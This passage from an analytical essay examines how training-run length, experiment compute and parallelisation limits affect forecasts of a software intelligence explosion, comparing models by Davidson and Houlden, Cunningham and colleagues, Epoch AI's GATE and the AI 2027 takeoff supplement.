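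The conclusion depends heavily on the pace of efficiency progress. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of this pace but calculate the threshold for only one of them. Applying their formula to the others gives:

| Yearly gain in training efficiency | What the estimate covers | Required gain in research per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining at small scale | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining at frontier scale | 18% |
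| 3-fold (their choice) | Pretraining | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | Pretraining and post-training | 13% |
| 10-fold | Pretraining and post-training | 7% |

In the last row, 9 percent per point would already be enough. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

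Training time doesn't change the threshold if the three quantities stay constant. As in the growth equation, a fixed delay slows progress but doesn't determine whether it accelerates. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) separates speed from acceleration more explicitly. It defines a reproduction number, like the one for an infectious disease, that shows whether small improvements grow or fade from one development cycle to the next, and it lists cycle length as a separate quantity to measure. If each cycle amplified a gain by 20 percent, the gain would roughly double in a year of three-month cycles and grow about ninefold in a year of one-month cycles.

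The three quantities may not stay constant, though, if training runs get shorter. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which algorithms work only at a sufficiently large scale:

C = min(A, T) × T

C is capability, A is training efficiency and T is training compute. As long as A stays below T, doubling A makes up for halving T, so a developer with a fixed number of chips can use efficiency gains to shorten training runs. Once A exceeds T, C equals T². Halving the length of a run then cuts capability to a quarter, and better algorithms cannot make up the loss.

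Real algorithms are less extreme, and they may depend on scale partly because of what researchers were looking for. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found methods suited to large runs because their computing power kept growing. If AI researchers had a fixed supply of chips and a reason to shorten runs, they would look for methods that work well with less computation.

Early AI contributions might also require less retraining than past progress did. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help less with new architectures than with work whose results are easy to check, such as running models more efficiently or getting better results from them. These improvements often leave the weights unchanged and can take effect at once. But if they soon reach a ceiling, progress would speed up only temporarily before depending again on slower work, such as developing new architectures.

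### Training as a stock that builds up

Davidson's compute-centric model of takeoff (2023) was an early attempt to link AI progress to automation step by step. It covers spending on chips, hardware research and partial automation as well as software. Its main idea is that AI trained with more effective compute can do more of the tasks people do. One parameter, the "FLOP gap", is how much more training compute AI needs to do all of these tasks than to start affecting the economy significantly. If the gap were four orders of magnitude and effective training compute grew tenfold a year, crossing it would take four years.

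Epoch AI adopted the FLOP gap for *GATE* and states explicitly how training builds up:

dC_T/dt = D(t)

C_T is the effective compute in the largest training run, and D(t) is the effective compute that goes into training at time t. An improvement in software immediately makes further training more effective, but the AI gets better only as that training accumulates. Training is continuous and never restarts. Davidson's spreadsheet with retraining treats training similarly.

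Epoch AI gives two reasons for this simplification. Training budgets grow so fast that the most recent training makes up most of the total, so its exact timing hardly matters. Developers also train models in many stages and can use early versions while training continues. The first reason is weaker in a software intelligence explosion, because the supply of chips is fixed and only better software can make recent training count for most of the total.

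The size of the error is easy to calculate for a fixed set of chips. If software improves at a steady rate g and training never stops, the accumulated stock equals today's rate of effective training times 1/g. A separate run of length L that ends today adds up to today's rate times L × e^(−gL), as in the formula for the best run length. For three-month runs, the comparison gives:

| Software doubling time | Accumulated stock compared with a new three-month run |
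|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.1 times as large |
| 2 months | 2.7 times |
| 1 month | 3.8 times |
| Half a month | 15 times |
| A quarter of a month | 490 times |

If developers always choose the best run length, assuming continuous training overstates the AI's training by a factor of 2.7 at any pace of progress. This constant factor matters little in a forecast that spans many orders of magnitude. But if runs stay at three months while software doubles every week, the assumption overstates training almost 500-fold. Continuous training is therefore a reasonable approximation only if runs can get shorter or developers can keep updating the same weights.

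For gains on an existing model, GATE has two separate mechanisms. Better software applies to all existing chips, so a developer can immediately run more AI workers. Longer reasoning also extends what a model can do, but only up to a limit:

C_(T+ι) = C_T × ι^(1/m)

Here ι (iota) is the factor by which a developer increases the computation used to run the model, and m is between about 1 and 2. In Epoch AI's example, m is 2 and the largest useful increase is 100-fold, which makes a model trained with 10^30 operations as capable as one trained with 10^31. Effective training compute has recently grown tenfold a year, so this gain is worth about a year of progress. It is available only once, and making the AI any more capable after that requires more training.

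GATE is less useful as a forecast of a software intelligence explosion because it represents software research by the money invested in it. In the model, AI speeds up research by making the economy richer, not by directly replacing researchers. In the interactive version, the speed of takeoff depends on the assumptions users enter.

### Estimates in human working time

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland's takeoff supplement to *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, relies less on growth equations. As Davidson and Houlden summarise it, the main input is an estimate of how long human researchers would need to develop superhuman AI without AI help. Speed-ups from automation then shorten this time. By a rough calculation, Davidson and Houlden's model gives about a 20 percent chance of an explosion faster than Kokotajlo and Lifland's median.

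If the human estimate includes time for training runs, dividing the whole estimate by a speed-up makes the strong, unstated assumption that the runs shorten by the same factor. The analysis for *AI 2027* puts the speed-up at 5-fold for an AI that matches the best human coders and 417-fold for one that matches the best AI researchers. A three-month run would shrink to 18 days with the 5-fold speed-up and to about five hours with the 417-fold one. An 18-day run looks feasible, but five hours is far below the rough estimate of nine days for the shortest efficient run on a 2026 cluster.

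The AI 2027 scenario relies on continual training. The developer of one model, Agent-2, updates its weights every day, so the model could benefit from many discoveries almost immediately. But OpenAI's Dota 2 project showed that a long series of updates can leave a model worse than one trained from scratch with the final methods.

Older forecasts allowed for even faster change. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought it plausible that AI could go from human level to superintelligence in days or weeks. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, didn't rule out a takeoff lasting seconds. No known method could train a frontier model in seconds, so a takeoff that fast would have to come from changes to an existing model.

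### Experiments and training runs

Sceptics often argue that AI research takes more than thought, because researchers also need chips to run experiments. If the number of researchers grew a thousandfold and the stock of chips stayed fixed, each researcher would have a thousandth as many chips as before for testing ideas. A shortage of chips for experiments makes improvements harder to find, whereas training time delays their use. A developer who was given the best possible training method would not need experiments to find it, but would still have to wait for the training run. Researchers would still need experiments to know what to train even if training took no time.

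Whitfill and Wu estimate the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computation in two models. Extra labour can largely make up for a shortage of computation only if the elasticity is above 1. From 27 yearly observations, they estimate 2.58 for the model based on total research compute and −0.10 for the one based on near-frontier experiments. Their model doesn't allow a negative value, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour adds nothing without more experiments.

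If the elasticity is below 1, an explosion requires improvements to make further proportional improvements easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this condition fairly implausible because, if it held, a constant number of human researchers could already cause an explosion.

Their data aren't enough to answer the question, because they had no figures for research compute and assumed that it was always one third of training compute. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI spent 90 percent of its 2024 R&D compute on experiments and 10 percent on final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio wouldn't change either elasticity if the true ratio was constant, but both could be wrong if it changed over time.

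AI researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* expected to make progress 40 percent more slowly with a tenth of the computation for experiments. If progress follows a power law, this gives computation a weight of about 0.22, less than half the weight in Davidson and Houlden's central case. The researchers were guessing about a modest change, so their estimates may not apply to a thousandfold increase in AI researchers.

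The two obstacles overlap when an experiment has to be almost as large as a frontier run. Testing an idea then takes about as long as training a frontier model with it, so the loop could be delayed by about three months for the test and another three for the training run. Smaller experiments avoid this. Whitfill and Wu consider a case in which researchers can predict frontier results from experiments a thousandth of the size. If such an experiment used the whole cluster as efficiently as a frontier run does, it would take about two hours instead of 90 days.

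Developers can also shorten a training run by pausing experiments to free up chips for it, then using every chip for research once it finishes. Experiments and training would each get the same total computation over the year. If final training runs used only 10 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, the whole R&D fleet could have completed all of them in about 37 days. This method requires no better algorithms, but the chips must be able to work together on one run, and it can't shorten training further once training uses the whole fleet.

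Dividing research among workers is a separate problem. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that standard growth models wrongly assume that any number of researchers can usefully work in parallel. With λ at 0.6, a thousand times as many researchers make progress 63 times as fast. If only a hundred times as many could usefully work at once, progress would be 16 times as fast. Epoch AI still expects that automating R&D would probably produce a technological explosion, though later.

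### If the explosion is short

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett (2025) doubt that a software intelligence explosion would yield more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress, while Davidson and Houlden expect at least several. A limit on total progress is a separate objection from retraining time, but it affects how much retraining time matters.

One order of magnitude is about 3.3 doublings. Research would take about 37 days if the first doubling took 11 days, Davidson and Houlden's middle estimate, and later doublings were no faster. A single new model could then include the whole gain. If its developer trained it for 90 days, training would take 71 percent of the total time. If the developer cut the run to 30 days, the model would have a little over three times the effective training compute of its predecessor instead of ten times.

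Progressively shorter training runs would help little in such a case, because there would be no improvements left to add to the later models. Davidson's N + 1 rule describes a long series of improvements, so it would understate the relative delay. Retraining therefore affects the timing of an explosion most if Erdil and Barnett are right, but that explosion would also be much less dramatic.

Few sceptics base their argument on the length of training runs. Ord comes closest, arguing that growth can't be singular unless generation times fall rapidly towards zero. Cunningham and colleagues list compute shortages, diminishing returns, data and political resistance as evidence against an acceleration, but not training time. Their list does include the amount of training compute, which a developer with a fixed set of chips can increase only by training for longer.

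The table compares the forecasts. A forecast that includes no delay for training will tend to overestimate the speed of progress, unless most gains come from changes to existing models.

| Forecast | Training time | Gains on an existing model | Resulting speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | No delay in the main simulation | Combined with all other software gains | 57% chance of at least three years of progress in one |
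| Davidson and colleagues (2026) | No delay | Better efficiency immediately supplies more AI labour | Singularity within six years |
| Cunningham and colleagues | No delay | Not separated in the calculation | No date; the feedback has a little over half the required strength |
| *GATE* | Training accumulates continuously | More AI workers at once; a limited gain from longer reasoning | Depends on the user's assumptions |
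| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Shrinks with the rest of the work if the human estimate includes it | Daily updates to one model in the scenario | Median faster than about 80% of Davidson and Houlden's cases |
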